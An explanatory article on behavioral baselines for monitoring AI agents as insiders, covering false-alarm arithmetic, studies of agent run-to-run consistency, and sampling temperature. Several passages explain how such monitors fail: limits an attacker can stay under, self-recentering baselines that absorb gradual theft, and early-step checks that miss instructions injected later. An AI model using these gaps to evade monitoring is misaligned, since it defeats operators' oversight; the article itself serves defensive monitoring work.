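# Setting anomaly baselines for AI agents that vary less than people do

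## What a behavioral baseline is and why agents need their own

A behavioral baseline is a statistical description of how a person, a machine or a program normally behaves. Security teams build one from past activity and score new activity against it. When new activity is very unlikely under the baseline, the monitoring software raises an alarm, which an analyst may investigate. Companies first used the method to catch insider threats, which include employees who abuse their access and outsiders who have obtained an employee's credentials. A password check can't catch either group because the password is correct, but an unusual sign-in time, such as three in the morning, might reveal them.

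More recently, companies have started handing work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a database search or a command that sends an email, and reading the results until it has finished. Agents need access to company systems, much as employees do, and security chiefs have begun to count them as insiders. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security company Trellix, in which insider risk from agents had shown up at 95% of companies.

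An agent that repeats one task may vary far less from day to day than a person does, so a limit that companies use to monitor staff can be much too loose for the agent. But with a limit fitted tightly to the agent, the alarm can go off every time somebody rewords a prompt or updates the model.

### Traces and configurations

An agent's baseline is built from traces. A trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's tool calls in one run, with their arguments, the results that came back and the final output. From a set of traces, an analyst can compute measures such as how many records the agent opened or which tools it called and in what order. *Why AI Agents Behave Like Insiders in the Agentic Enterprise*, published by Exabeam, which sells this kind of monitoring, lists four things to watch for: changes in execution patterns, unexpected use of APIs (the interfaces through which one program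 calls another), access beyond the normal boundaries of a workflow, and violations of guardrails. Detecting guardrail violations doesn't require a baseline, because guardrails are plain rules. A monitor can enforce a ban on opening payroll files from the agent's first day, but it needs a record of earlier execution patterns to tell whether they have changed.

That record can be hard to get. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, relays a software company security chief's example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it, especially if the agent existed for a single job or ran several layers deep inside another process. An agent that short-lived has no history of its own, so any baseline for it has to come from earlier agents that did the same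 job with the same model version, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools and settings.

Configuration matters for long-lived agents too, because changing any part of it can change the agent's behavior from the next run onward. People have no close equivalent. A clerk who gets a memo from the manager still behaves mostly the same way the next day.

Companies already own software for this work, called user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA). It profiles people, accounts and machines from their past activity and flags departures from each one's usual pattern for an analyst to investigate. Vendors are now extending it to agents. Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, for example, adds a second layer of analytics for agents to the company's existing UEBA. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece from August 2026, argues that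 agents need their own baselines and points out that the industry's effective tools came from many years of trying to understand human behavior.

### Improbable and harmful are different things

An anomaly is behavior that is improbable under the baseline, whether or not it is harmful. A healthcare security leader in Pogorelec's article described authorized users who access the organization's systems several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A monitor that flags any return after a long absence will flag these users' legitimate work.

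The reverse case, in which harmful behavior is common, is worse. Suppose a refund agent has, on every run since it went live, copied the customer's card details into a log that half the company can read. The copying is among the most probable behaviors on record, so no baseline built from those runs will ever flag it. An attacker who knows roughly where the limit is can also stay under it.

Exabeam argues that a security team must ask both whether an agent had permission for an action and whether the action makes sense for that agent and workflow at that moment. This is reasonable, but a baseline can help answer only part of the second question. It can show that the action is rare for the agent, but an analyst with limited time has to find out whether there was a good reason for it.

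How much of that time a monitor wastes depends on two quantities that are easy to confuse. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of alarms that are real. A monitor can have a very low false-alarm rate and still have very low precision if the base rate, the share of all runs that are harmful, is low enough. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% will flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless runs. Even if it also catches all ten harmful ones, the analyst has about 110 alarms to review and only ten are real, so the precision is about 9%.

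Real alert queues are no better. According to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), AI-related alerts in security operations centers, the teams that watch a company's systems for attacks, rose 685% from February to June 2026. Of these alerts, 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. The figures cover AI-related alerts in general, so 5.8% is not the precision of behavioral baselines. It does give an idea of the queue that any new alarm will join.

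### A clerk and an agent

Suppose a clerk opens an average of 40 customer records a day, with a standard deviation (how far a typical day falls from the average) of 15. An agent doing similar work also averages 40 a day, but with a standard deviation of 2. If the security team follows a common rule of thumb and sets the alarm at three standard deviations above the mean, it sounds above 40 + 3 × 15 = 85 records for the clerk and above 40 + 3 × 2 = 46 for the agent.

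Now suppose each of them has a day of 60 records, which is 20 over the mean. That is 1.3 standard deviations for the clerk, an ordinary busy day, but ten for the agent. If the agent's daily counts follow a bell curve, a day like that should essentially never happen, so something has almost certainly changed.

The argument so far favors giving the agent its own tight limit, but such a limit can cause frequent false alarms after a harmless edit to the system prompt. For example, a new line might ask the agent to look at a customer's previous order before replying, and the extra lookups might raise the agent's mean from 40 to 48. The old limit of 46 is then one standard deviation below the new mean. About 84% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the alarm sounds on about five days out of six, compared with roughly one day in 740 before the edit.

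Had the clerk's mean moved by the same eight records, hardly anyone would have noticed:

| | Clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean records per day | 40 | 40 |
| Standard deviation | 15 | 2 |
| Alarm sounds above | 85 | 46 |
| Distance of a 60-record day from the mean | 1.3 standard deviations | 10 standard deviations |
| Harmless days with an alarm | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Harmless days with an alarm once the mean is 48 | 0.7% | 84% |

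The agent's steady behavior makes its misbehavior easy to see, but it makes every harmless change easy to see too. In the Trellix survey that Pogorelec reported, detection and response took 15 hours on average. No team will give that much attention to an alarm that goes off on five days out of six, and I suspect someone will mute it after a week or two.

The obvious fixes all have drawbacks. Giving the agent the clerk's limit of 85 would stop the prompt edit from causing false alarms, but a thief could then use the agent to copy an extra 30 records a day and almost never set off the alarm. The team could instead re-center the baseline on 48, which puts the limit at 54 and brings false alarms back to one day in 740. But someone would have to tell the security team about the edit, and the agent would have to run under the new prompt long enough to establish its new mean. A worse problem is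 that a thief who takes eight records a day through the agent also moves the mean to 48, and the daily count looks the same in both cases. A baseline that re-centers automatically will therefore adjust to the theft just as it adjusts to the edit.

Vendors' examples tend to be easier cases than this one. In Pillar Security's *Missing Agent-Specific Anomaly Detection*, a coding agent normally makes 5 tool calls per session, but a compromised session makes 200. The central alerting system has only generic application baselines, so it misses the spike. This is a fair argument for giving the agent its own baseline. But almost any such baseline would catch a fortyfold jump, even with a carelessly set limit, so the example doesn't help decide how tight the limit should be in the difficult range between 46 and 85.

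### What security teams report about their own baselines

Many organizations have not yet reached this problem. In November 2026, the security company Abnormal AI published its *2026 State of Behavioral Security Report*, based on a survey of security professionals. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that 46% of them said they could not establish safe baselines for agent activity.

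The 46% result has circulated in several wordings. In Pogorelec's account, nearly half of respondents said their organizations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for normal agent behavior. These are probably the same people as Geller's 46%. The press release headline on Abnormal AI's *News & Press* page makes a bigger claim, that nearly half of security teams "can't tell what normal behavior looks like" for agents. The wording about effectiveness is safer to rely on, because a team can have a fair idea of what its agents do and still be very bad at keeping a baseline current.

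About two in five respondents, meanwhile, rated their organizations very or extremely effective. Together the two groups leave only about one respondent in seven in between, which is odd because self-ratings usually draw many lukewarm answers. The difference may come from who has baselines for agents. While 76.2% of respondents reported that their organizations maintain baselines for user sign-ins and authentication, only about half reported the same for agents. Perhaps those without a baseline for agents mostly answered "not at all effective", and those with one mostly felt good about it. If so, the survey shows who has started baselining agents but gives little evidence on whether the existing baselines work well.

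About 72% of respondents thought their organizations would be better at catching odd behavior in a non-human identity than in a person. A non-human identity is an account that software uses to authenticate and reach other systems, so the category includes both agents and the service account that runs a scheduled backup. The answer fits poorly with the rest of the survey, since baselines for service accounts and API integrations were no more common than baselines for agents. Respondents may have been thinking of the scheduled backup, which is easy to profile because it does the same thing at the same hour. Or they may have assumed that machines are predictable and people are not. That assumption needs testing for agents, and respondents' confidence doesn't show how many incidents their organizations catch.

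Abnormal AI also has a stake in the answers. *Abnormal Extends Behavioral Security Platform* (2026), a July announcement, describes the company's business as learning what normal looks like for every identity and detecting deviations, and the company sells a product for spotting risky or malicious agent behavior in cloud environments. It benefits from the findings that nearly half the market lacks this capability and that 43% of respondents named agents as the area of behavioral monitoring where their organizations would invest most over the next two years, more than three times the share for the next most common answer. The figures are opinions that a seller collected about the need for its product, but that doesn't make them wrong. Two in five respondents were already satisfied, a result that a company trying to create demand is unlikely to have invented.

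Some agents would be hard to baseline by any method. As Pogorelec notes, an agent can gather information from several systems and choose steps that nobody specified, and to assess what it did, a security team may need to know its assignment and whose permissions it was using. If the assignment changes every hour, a single average over all the agent's work is close to meaningless. An agent that does one job in one configuration, like the one with the 40 records, is a much better candidate, provided that real agents are anywhere near as steady as the standard deviation of 2 in that example.

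## Measuring how much an agent's behavior varies

Practitioners disagree about whether agents vary less than people. An anonymous wiki page, *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, describes agents as more constrained and predictable than humans because developers usually build an agent's logic for one deployment. Exabeam's *Six Shifts in Insider Risk for the Agentic Enterprise* takes nearly the opposite view, that two executions of the same task "can produce entirely different behavioral paths". TechRadar also considers people more predictable, because most keep regular hours and use the same few applications, while an agent may have good reason to be working at three in the morning.

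These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different measures. An agent can call the same tools in the same order on every run and still word its emails differently each time, or use twice as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write, and that providers bill for) on one run as on another. Several research groups have run agents repeatedly on identical tasks since 2025, and how consistent they found the agents to be depends heavily on which part of the trace they compared.

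### Tool calls and their arguments

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, on 19 office tasks. Each model did each task ten times, which produced 1,140 traces. The simulated tools, such as contact lookup, calendar and email, always returned the same result for the same input, so every difference between runs came from the model.

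Yagubyan uses two main measures. Tool-sequence similarity compares the lists of tool names from two runs. It divides the edit distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list into the other) by the length of the longer list, then subtracts the result from 1. Argument consistency compares the arguments the agent passed to the tools. At each step, it divides the number of values that both runs share by the number of distinct values across the two runs, then averages over the steps.

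Suppose a refund agent handles the same complaint twice:

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find customer: name = Alice Moreno | Find customer: name = Alice Moreno |
| 2 | Issue refund: order = 118, amount = $40, reason = damaged | Issue refund: order = 118, amount = $40, reason = arrived broken |
| 3 | Send email: to = Alice's address, body = "Your refund is on its way" | Send email: to = Alice's address, body = "We have refunded your $40" |

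The tool names match, so tool-sequence similarity is 1 − 0/3 = 1. Argument similarity is 1 in step 1. In step 2 the runs share two of four distinct values, which gives 0.5, and in step 3 they share one of three, which gives 0.33. The average argument similarity is 0.61.

If run B instead uses exactly run A's arguments but looks up the refund policy between steps 1 and 2, the tool-sequence similarity is 0.75, because there is one insertion in a list of four. Argument consistency drops to 0.33, even though every shared call is identical. This is because the measure compares the runs step by step, so it pairs the policy lookup with the refund and the refund with the email, and both pairs score zero.

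Across all models and tasks, tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency averaged 0.69. The final text matched exactly in fewer than 5% of cases. Yagubyan concludes that agents keep to a procedure and vary the details, which is probably right. How much more the details vary is less certain, because a single extra call lowers argument consistency far more than tool-sequence similarity, as the example shows. Yagubyan acknowledges that argument consistency reflects differences in the sequence of calls as well as in their arguments.

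Vague instructions made the agents less consistent. On four deliberately underspecified tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", argument consistency was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on the other tasks, and tool-sequence similarity was 0.79, compared with 0.89. Llama kept to one tool sequence less well than the other five models (0.71, compared with 0.87 to 0.92), but the differences between models in argument consistency were not statistically significant. A security team that wants more consistent arguments may gain more by making the task description more specific than by switching models.

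Yagubyan also scored every trace for correctness. Runs were correct 90.2% of the time where tool sequences were most alike and 61.2% of the time where they were least alike. Argument consistency didn't predict correctness, and Yagubyan calls variation in the arguments benign. That is true for completing the task, but a security monitor shouldn't ignore this variation. If a thief gets the refund agent to send a customer list to an outside address, the tool names may stay the same and only the recipient changes. The average of 0.69 also combines arguments that vary by very different amounts. Search queries and message bodies change from run to run, while the recipient of an email about Alice's refund should rarely change. A monitor would do better to measure each argument separately.

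When two runs differed, the first difference fell within the first two steps 60% of the time. This doesn't support Yagubyan's inference that a monitor checking only the first two tool calls would capture 60% of all behavioral variance, because the figure measures when runs first differ, not how much they differ overall. Two runs that differ only in the format of a date at step 1 would count as an early difference, even though they vary less than two runs that agree until step 5 and share nothing afterward. The tasks were also short, averaging 1.9 tool calls for the easy ones and 3.0 for the hard ones, so there were few later steps in which a first difference could occur. A monitor that checks only the first two calls would also miss any change in behavior caused by a malicious instruction that the agent reads in an email at step 3.

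### Longer tasks

Two 2026 studies by Aman Mehta tested agents on longer or more open work. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta ran four models on 200 questions that require looking up several facts, for a total of 8,000 runs. The agents took between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs, depending on the model. Yagubyan's range on office tasks was 1.6 to 3.3. Both ranges show much less variation than the entirely different paths Exabeam describes, and they suggest that a team could list an agent's usual routes. But ten runs won't reveal every legitimate route. A route that the agent takes one time in 50 has about an 82% chance of not appearing in ten runs. If it is missed, it will look like an anomaly when it first appears.

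The results for software work are much less clear-cut. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran each of four models five times on each of 50 real bugs from Python projects. The main measure was the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the number of steps. Mehta also compared the commands the agents ran and the patches (code changes) they submitted, with higher similarity meaning steadier behavior.

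| Model | Average steps | Variation in steps | Similarity of commands | Similarity of patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.3 | 17.7% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | 10.5 | 30.3% | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5 | 44.9% | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6 | 58.1% | 0.12 | 0.31 |

The model with the steadiest step counts had the least similar patches. Gemini's commands were the most alike, partly because it sometimes got stuck repeating the same ones. Across all 200 combinations of model and bug, variation in step count correlated only very weakly with differences in commands (0.14) and negligibly with differences in patches. So a monitor can infer very little about what an agent did from a normal step count.

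The low command similarity can be consistent with Yagubyan's 0.87 because the agents had different tools. Yagubyan's could choose among ten separately named tools. Mehta's worked through a single command line, so every call had the same tool name and only the command text distinguished one call from another. If a monitor records only tool names for such an agent, two runs can differ only in length. A run of 20 commands and a run of 25 would have a tool-sequence similarity of 0.8 even if they had no command in common.

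These percentages can be roughly compared with those for the clerk and the agent in the earlier example. The clerk's standard deviation of 15 on a mean of 40 gives a coefficient of variation of 37.5%, and the agent's standard deviation of 2 gives 5%. All four coding agents are well above 5%. GPT-5 is not far below the clerk, and Gemini and Llama are above the clerk.

The 5% could still be realistic, because the example used daily totals and Mehta measured single runs. If similar runs vary independently, the coefficient of variation of their total is that of a single run divided by the square root of the number of runs. An agent that makes 36 similar runs a day, each varying by 30%, has a daily total that varies by only 30/√36 = 5%. This requires the number and type of runs to stay the same from day to day. A daily total also makes one bad run hard to see, since it is only one of 36.

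Mehta's results also show that an agent can be consistently wrong. GPT-5 submitted a patch on every run, but only 44% of its patches passed the project's tests. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five of its patches failed, and those failed patches were far more alike than patches for unrelated bugs. The agent had misread the bug report in much the same way each time. A baseline built from these runs would treat the wrong fix as normal, just as a baseline for the refund agent that copies card details on every run would treat the copying as normal.

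### Customer service and open-ended questions

The broadest consistency data come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), in which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models with five runs per task on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, agents look up and change bookings at airline customers' request. In GAIA, they answer questions that require browsing the web, reading files and running code.

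Three of their scores are directly relevant to baselines. Each runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no variation. The first compares the mix of actions in two runs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of frequencies differ. The second compares the order of actions, using the same formula as Yagubyan's tool-sequence similarity. The third, the resource score, covers quantities such as cost, time and API calls, and equals e raised to minus the average coefficient of variation. The ranges below cover the agents listed in Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Consistency on GAIA*.

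| | Customer service | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of actions | 0.82–0.89 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Order of actions | 0.70–0.79 | 0.49–0.73 |
| Resources | 0.77–0.85 | 0.54–0.69 |

Undoing the exponential in the resource scores shows that customer-service agents on τ-bench varied by roughly 16% to 26% from run to run, and agents answering open-ended questions on GAIA by roughly 37% to 62%. The steadiest agent on GAIA was about as variable as the clerk. This difference between the benchmarks makes sense because an airline's booking system allows only a few sensible ways to change a flight, while the web has many places to look up a fact. Some of the variation on τ-bench may also come from the customer, who is played by another language model.

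Rabanser and colleagues emphasize that agents repeat the mix of their actions better than the order, a pattern they call "what but not when". Some of this gap is built into the formulas. Two runs with the same order must have the same mix, but not vice versa, and the scores are defined so that the mix can never score lower than the order. Still, the gap on GAIA is often 0.15 or more, which suggests that a limit on how often an agent uses each tool can be tighter than a limit on the sequence.

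The order scores are below Yagubyan's average of 0.87 even on the structured benchmark, although the Princeton team set the sampling temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it and Yagubyan used 1. Sampling temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities from which a model draws its next token. The tasks and tools apparently affected these scores more than the temperature did.

The data don't show that better models are steadier. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and the Princeton team suggests this is because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released in April or May 2026. On an overall reliability score that includes consistency, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did no better on GAIA than their predecessors. A company that upgrades its agent's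 model shouldn't expect to tighten its limits.

### Tokens and cost

Token counts are attractive for monitoring because providers already record them for billing, but they vary a lot. For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. On average the most expensive run of a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in the extreme case it used 30 times as many tokens. In the more expensive runs, agents tended to view and edit the same files repeatedly.

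Other studies of coding agents found a similar spread. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each task ten times, and the most expensive run typically used about 2.5 times as many input tokens as the cheapest. The number of files read varied even more, which makes it harder for security teams to limit the kind of count they would most like to limit. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a typical geometric standard deviation of 1.34 for cost, so about two-thirds of runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount.

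The three results fit together well. In ten draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest are on average about three standard deviations apart. If each standard deviation multiplies the cost by 1.34, that gap is a factor of 1.34³, or 2.4, close to the 2.5 in the study with ten repeats. In four draws the gap is about two standard deviations, and 1.34² is 1.8, close to the factor of two that Bai and colleagues found. So 1.34 per standard deviation is a fair first guess for how much the cost of a coding task varies between runs. With that spread, a limit three standard deviations above the typical run would be 2.4 times its cost.

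A bell curve describes ordinary runs well but not extreme ones. With this spread, it would essentially never produce a thirtyfold difference between runs of the same problem, yet one occurred with no attacker involved. A false-alarm rate calculated from the bell curve will therefore be too low for such an agent.

These figures come from coding agents, but high variation isn't confined to one kind of benchmark. *TokenCast* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 eight or sixteen times on each of 48 tasks and reports that token use varied widely on all four of its benchmarks. The quality of an agent's work varies too. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared six pairings of coding agent and model on a prediction problem. The pairings' average scores spanned 0.0095, while the median pairing's runs had a standard deviation of 0.0107, so a single run's score wasn't enough to identify the pairing that produced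 it.

### Comparisons with people

Testing the premise that agents vary less than people requires measurements of both. Many studies have compared models with humans, mostly to find out whether a model can stand in for survey respondents or players in an economic game, and they usually find that the model's answers cluster together.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 598 people who had rated in a survey, on a scale from 1 to 6, how strongly they would express various emotions. Each model answered the same questions 190 times. The paper measured spread as the effective number of ratings in use, which is the number of equally popular ratings that would produce the same entropy. American participants used the equivalent of 4.94 ratings, and models playing Americans used 2.79. Raising the temperature to the highest value that still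 gave coherent answers made no significant difference for most of the models.

Games and opinion surveys give similar results. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies that used models to simulate people. Of the nine that examined how much the answers varied, seven found less variation than among humans. In one game, each player guesses a number, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human guesses, such as 33 and 50, but rarely chose the less popular ones.

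*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) cites several recent findings that models' writing is also less diverse than people's. One of these, by Wright and colleagues, is that 27 models produced a narrower set of claims than basic web searches did. The paper's own experiments compare finished models with earlier versions of the same models, so they don't provide a new comparison with people.

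Most of these studies compare one model with a crowd, so they don't prove that agents need tighter limits than employees. The emotion survey compared hundreds of people with repeated samples from each model, whereas a company's monitor compares a clerk with the same clerk's past behavior. If each participant would have given the same rating every time, then the model, which spread its answers over nearly three ratings, varied more than any of them. The studies do support the conclusion that a group of agents running on the same model will probably be more alike than a group of employees. That matters for peer groups, in which a monitor compares each member with others who do similar work.

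The tasks also differ. A survey answer is one choice from a short list, while an agent's run at work can involve dozens of choices, each depending on what the last tool returned, so small differences can grow. People at work also vary for reasons that no survey captures, such as taking holidays, covering for colleagues and falling behind.

A direct test would have people and agents repeat the same workplace tasks several times, record both in the same logs, and compare how much each varies around its own average. No such study appears to have been published. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) comes closest, comparing the computer activity of human workers and agents. Without such a test, the idea that an agent varies less than the employee it works beside is plausible for narrow, well-specified tasks but unproven in general.

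### Variation within and between tasks

An agent can also look erratic because it does several jobs. Suppose a bank's agent handles both address changes, which need only a few customer records, and disputed payments, which need many. The number of records it reads will vary widely over a week even if it does each job the same way every time.

Statisticians separate the two effects by splitting the total variance (the square of the standard deviation) into a part within tasks and a part between them:

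total variance = within-task variance + between-task variance

Within-task variance comes from repeated runs of the same task, and between-task variance comes from differences among the tasks' averages. If the within-task standard deviation is 1 record and the between-task standard deviation is 6 records, the total variance is 1² + 6² = 37, and the total standard deviation is √37, or about 6.1 records.

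Suppose a run opens 5 more records than its task's average. If the security team keeps a conditional baseline, meaning a separate one for each type of task and each configuration, the run is 5 standard deviations out and triggers an alarm. If the team pools all runs into one baseline and the task's average equals the overall mean, the run is only 5/6.1 = 0.8 standard deviations out, which is ordinary. The pooled baseline is even worse for a task whose average is 6 records below the overall mean. A run with 5 extra records then falls slightly below that mean, and an agent could open 24 extra records before reaching a limit of three standard deviations.

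A team's gain from the split depends on the share of the variance that lies between tasks, called the intraclass correlation. In this example, the share is 36/37, or 97%. The pooled standard deviation is 1/√(1 − share) times the within-task one, or 6.1 times here.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the between-task share for agents that answered each GAIA question 64 times. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.77 for GPT-5, depending on the difficulty level, and from 0.30 to 0.66 for GPT-4o. In the same formula, these shares give factors between 1.2 and 2.1, far less than 6.1. But they are based on whether answers were correct, and a right-or-wrong score can vary quite differently from a count of records or tokens. The between-task share may well be higher for tokens. In Bai and colleagues' data, the problem that used the most tokens averaged about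 7 million more than the one that used the fewest, while repeated runs of one problem typically differed by a factor of two.

Differences in token use are another reason to keep a separate baseline for each configuration. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. Summarizing earlier research, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) concludes that token use depends on the model, the programming language and the scaffold (the software that runs the loop around the model). It depends only weakly on how difficult experts think the task is. Of the problems that experts rated as taking under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. A team that sorts tasks into easy and hard by human judgment may therefore get groups that poorly predict how many tokens the agent will use.

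Even within one configuration, a single within-task standard deviation won't fit every task, because expensive tasks vary more. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, the spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost. Working with ratios, or equivalently logarithms, removes most of this difference between tasks. If one standard deviation is a factor of 1.34, a run that costs 2.4 times the typical amount for its task is three standard deviations out, whether that amount is ten cents or ten dollars.

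These measurements require enough runs of each task. Mustahsan and colleagues found that their estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks but needed at least 32 on complex ones. Most of the studies described here used between four and ten, which is too few to reliably estimate the spread for any single task, though their averages over many tasks are reasonably reliable.

Real agents probably also vary more than these experiments suggest, because researchers repeat an identical request, and Yagubyan even kept the tools' answers fixed. A deployed refund agent gets a different customer and complaint each time, so the spread within a type of task includes differences between customers as well as the model's own variation. If the customers add a standard deviation of 2 records to the agent's own 1, the combined standard deviation is √5, or about 2.2. The run that opened 5 extra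 records is then only 2.2 standard deviations above the mean and doesn't trigger an alarm set at three.

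## How sampling temperature and serving conditions change the spread

An agent's own variation begins with how its model picks each token. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The sampling temperature, T, enters in the conversion:

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of option i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose there are three options with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top option has a probability of 7.39/11.11 = 0.67. A lower temperature stretches the gaps between the scores before the conversion, and a higher one shrinks them:

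| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the option with the highest score.

The effect of temperature depends on how far the top option's logit is above the others. If there are only two options and their logits differ by 10, the top option's probability is 99.995% at T = 1 and 99.3% at T = 2. An agent whose model is nearly certain at every step will behave much the same at either temperature.

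Many token changes only reword a sentence. But *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a different token can also produce a different tool call, whose result becomes part of the input to later steps, so small choices add up. If an agent takes its usual option 98% of the time at each step, it completes its usual path over 20 steps with a probability of 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%, and about one run in three departs from it somewhere. The probability of completing the usual path is 94% over 3 steps and 34% over 53 steps, the average length of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's runs on Mehta's software bugs.

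A coding agent can therefore look far more erratic than an office agent that is equally steady at each step, just because it takes more steps. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but one departure can lead to several more, or the agent can return to its usual path after a single extra lookup.

### What changed at temperature 0

If temperature were the main source of variation, setting it to 0 should make an agent nearly repeat itself. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran the largest test of this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). They ran three open-weight models on 500 real software issues, with two scaffolds and two temperatures, ten times each, for 60,000 traces in total. One temperature was 0 and the other was the setting each model's developers recommend: 0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2.

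Temperature 0 delayed the point at which two runs of the same task first differed, but that point still came very early in the run. The median moved from token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, nano-agent, and from token 9 to token 32 for Qwen3-32B.

The success rate, meaning the share of the 500 issues that the agent resolved in one pass, was no steadier at temperature 0. The table gives the standard deviation of the ten success rates in percentage points:

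| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The standard deviation rose in four of the six rows and fell in none. The increases could be due to chance, because a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. But if temperature 0 had removed most of the variation, the drop would have been easy to see even with ten runs.

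These figures measure the spread in outcomes, but a security monitor watches actions, and either can vary more than the other. Two runs may fix the same bug after reading quite different files, and an agent that always fails has no spread in outcomes, however much its actions vary. In a success rate over 500 issues, lucky runs on some issues can also cancel unlucky runs on others. So the table doesn't rule out that agents chose their tools or files more consistently at temperature 0. The position of the first differing token is closer to a measure of actions, but it counts a reworded thought the same as a new tool call.

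Sometimes a change in the wording of an agent's reasoning leads to a different tool call. In one example from Bjarnason and colleagues, Qwen3-32B was run twice at temperature 0 on the task of adding a method to Django, a Python web framework. The reasoning in the two runs was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. The first run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded. A monitor that counts the files an agent searches would have recorded quite different values for the two runs, even though the task and configuration were the same.

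Lowering the temperature can also change an agent's average behavior. Running in nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview resolved 31.4% of the issues at temperature 1 but 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 hardly changed, at 63.5% and 63.8%. An agent that resolves a third fewer issues is probably doing something different on many tasks, so a baseline measured at the old temperature may no longer fit.

### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

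Anthropic's *Migration guide*, for developers switching between Claude models, says that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs, and the measurements support this. But *Temperature*, a page in the model maker Cohere's documentation, still says that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output".

The reason is that computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors keep more digits, but order can still change their results, and a model's scores come from enormous numbers of such sums.

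The order of the additions depends partly on other people's requests, because a server saves time by processing several requests together in a batch, and the order changes with the batch size. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again under load so that they shared batches. The outputs usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and a few matched for all 512. After the first difference, most diverged quickly.

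A rounding error changes the output only if two options were already close in probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities when the same questions were batched with different requests. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The pattern was similar for all the models tested. An agent will therefore be most exposed to rounding at steps where no token is close to certain, which are also the steps where temperature matters most.

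### Cached prefixes and quantization

Prefix caching, like batching, can cause variation. An agent sends its whole transcript back to the model at every step, so most servers save the intermediate results for the part they have already processed and reuse them. A cached result can differ slightly from a recomputed one because they come from additions in different orders.

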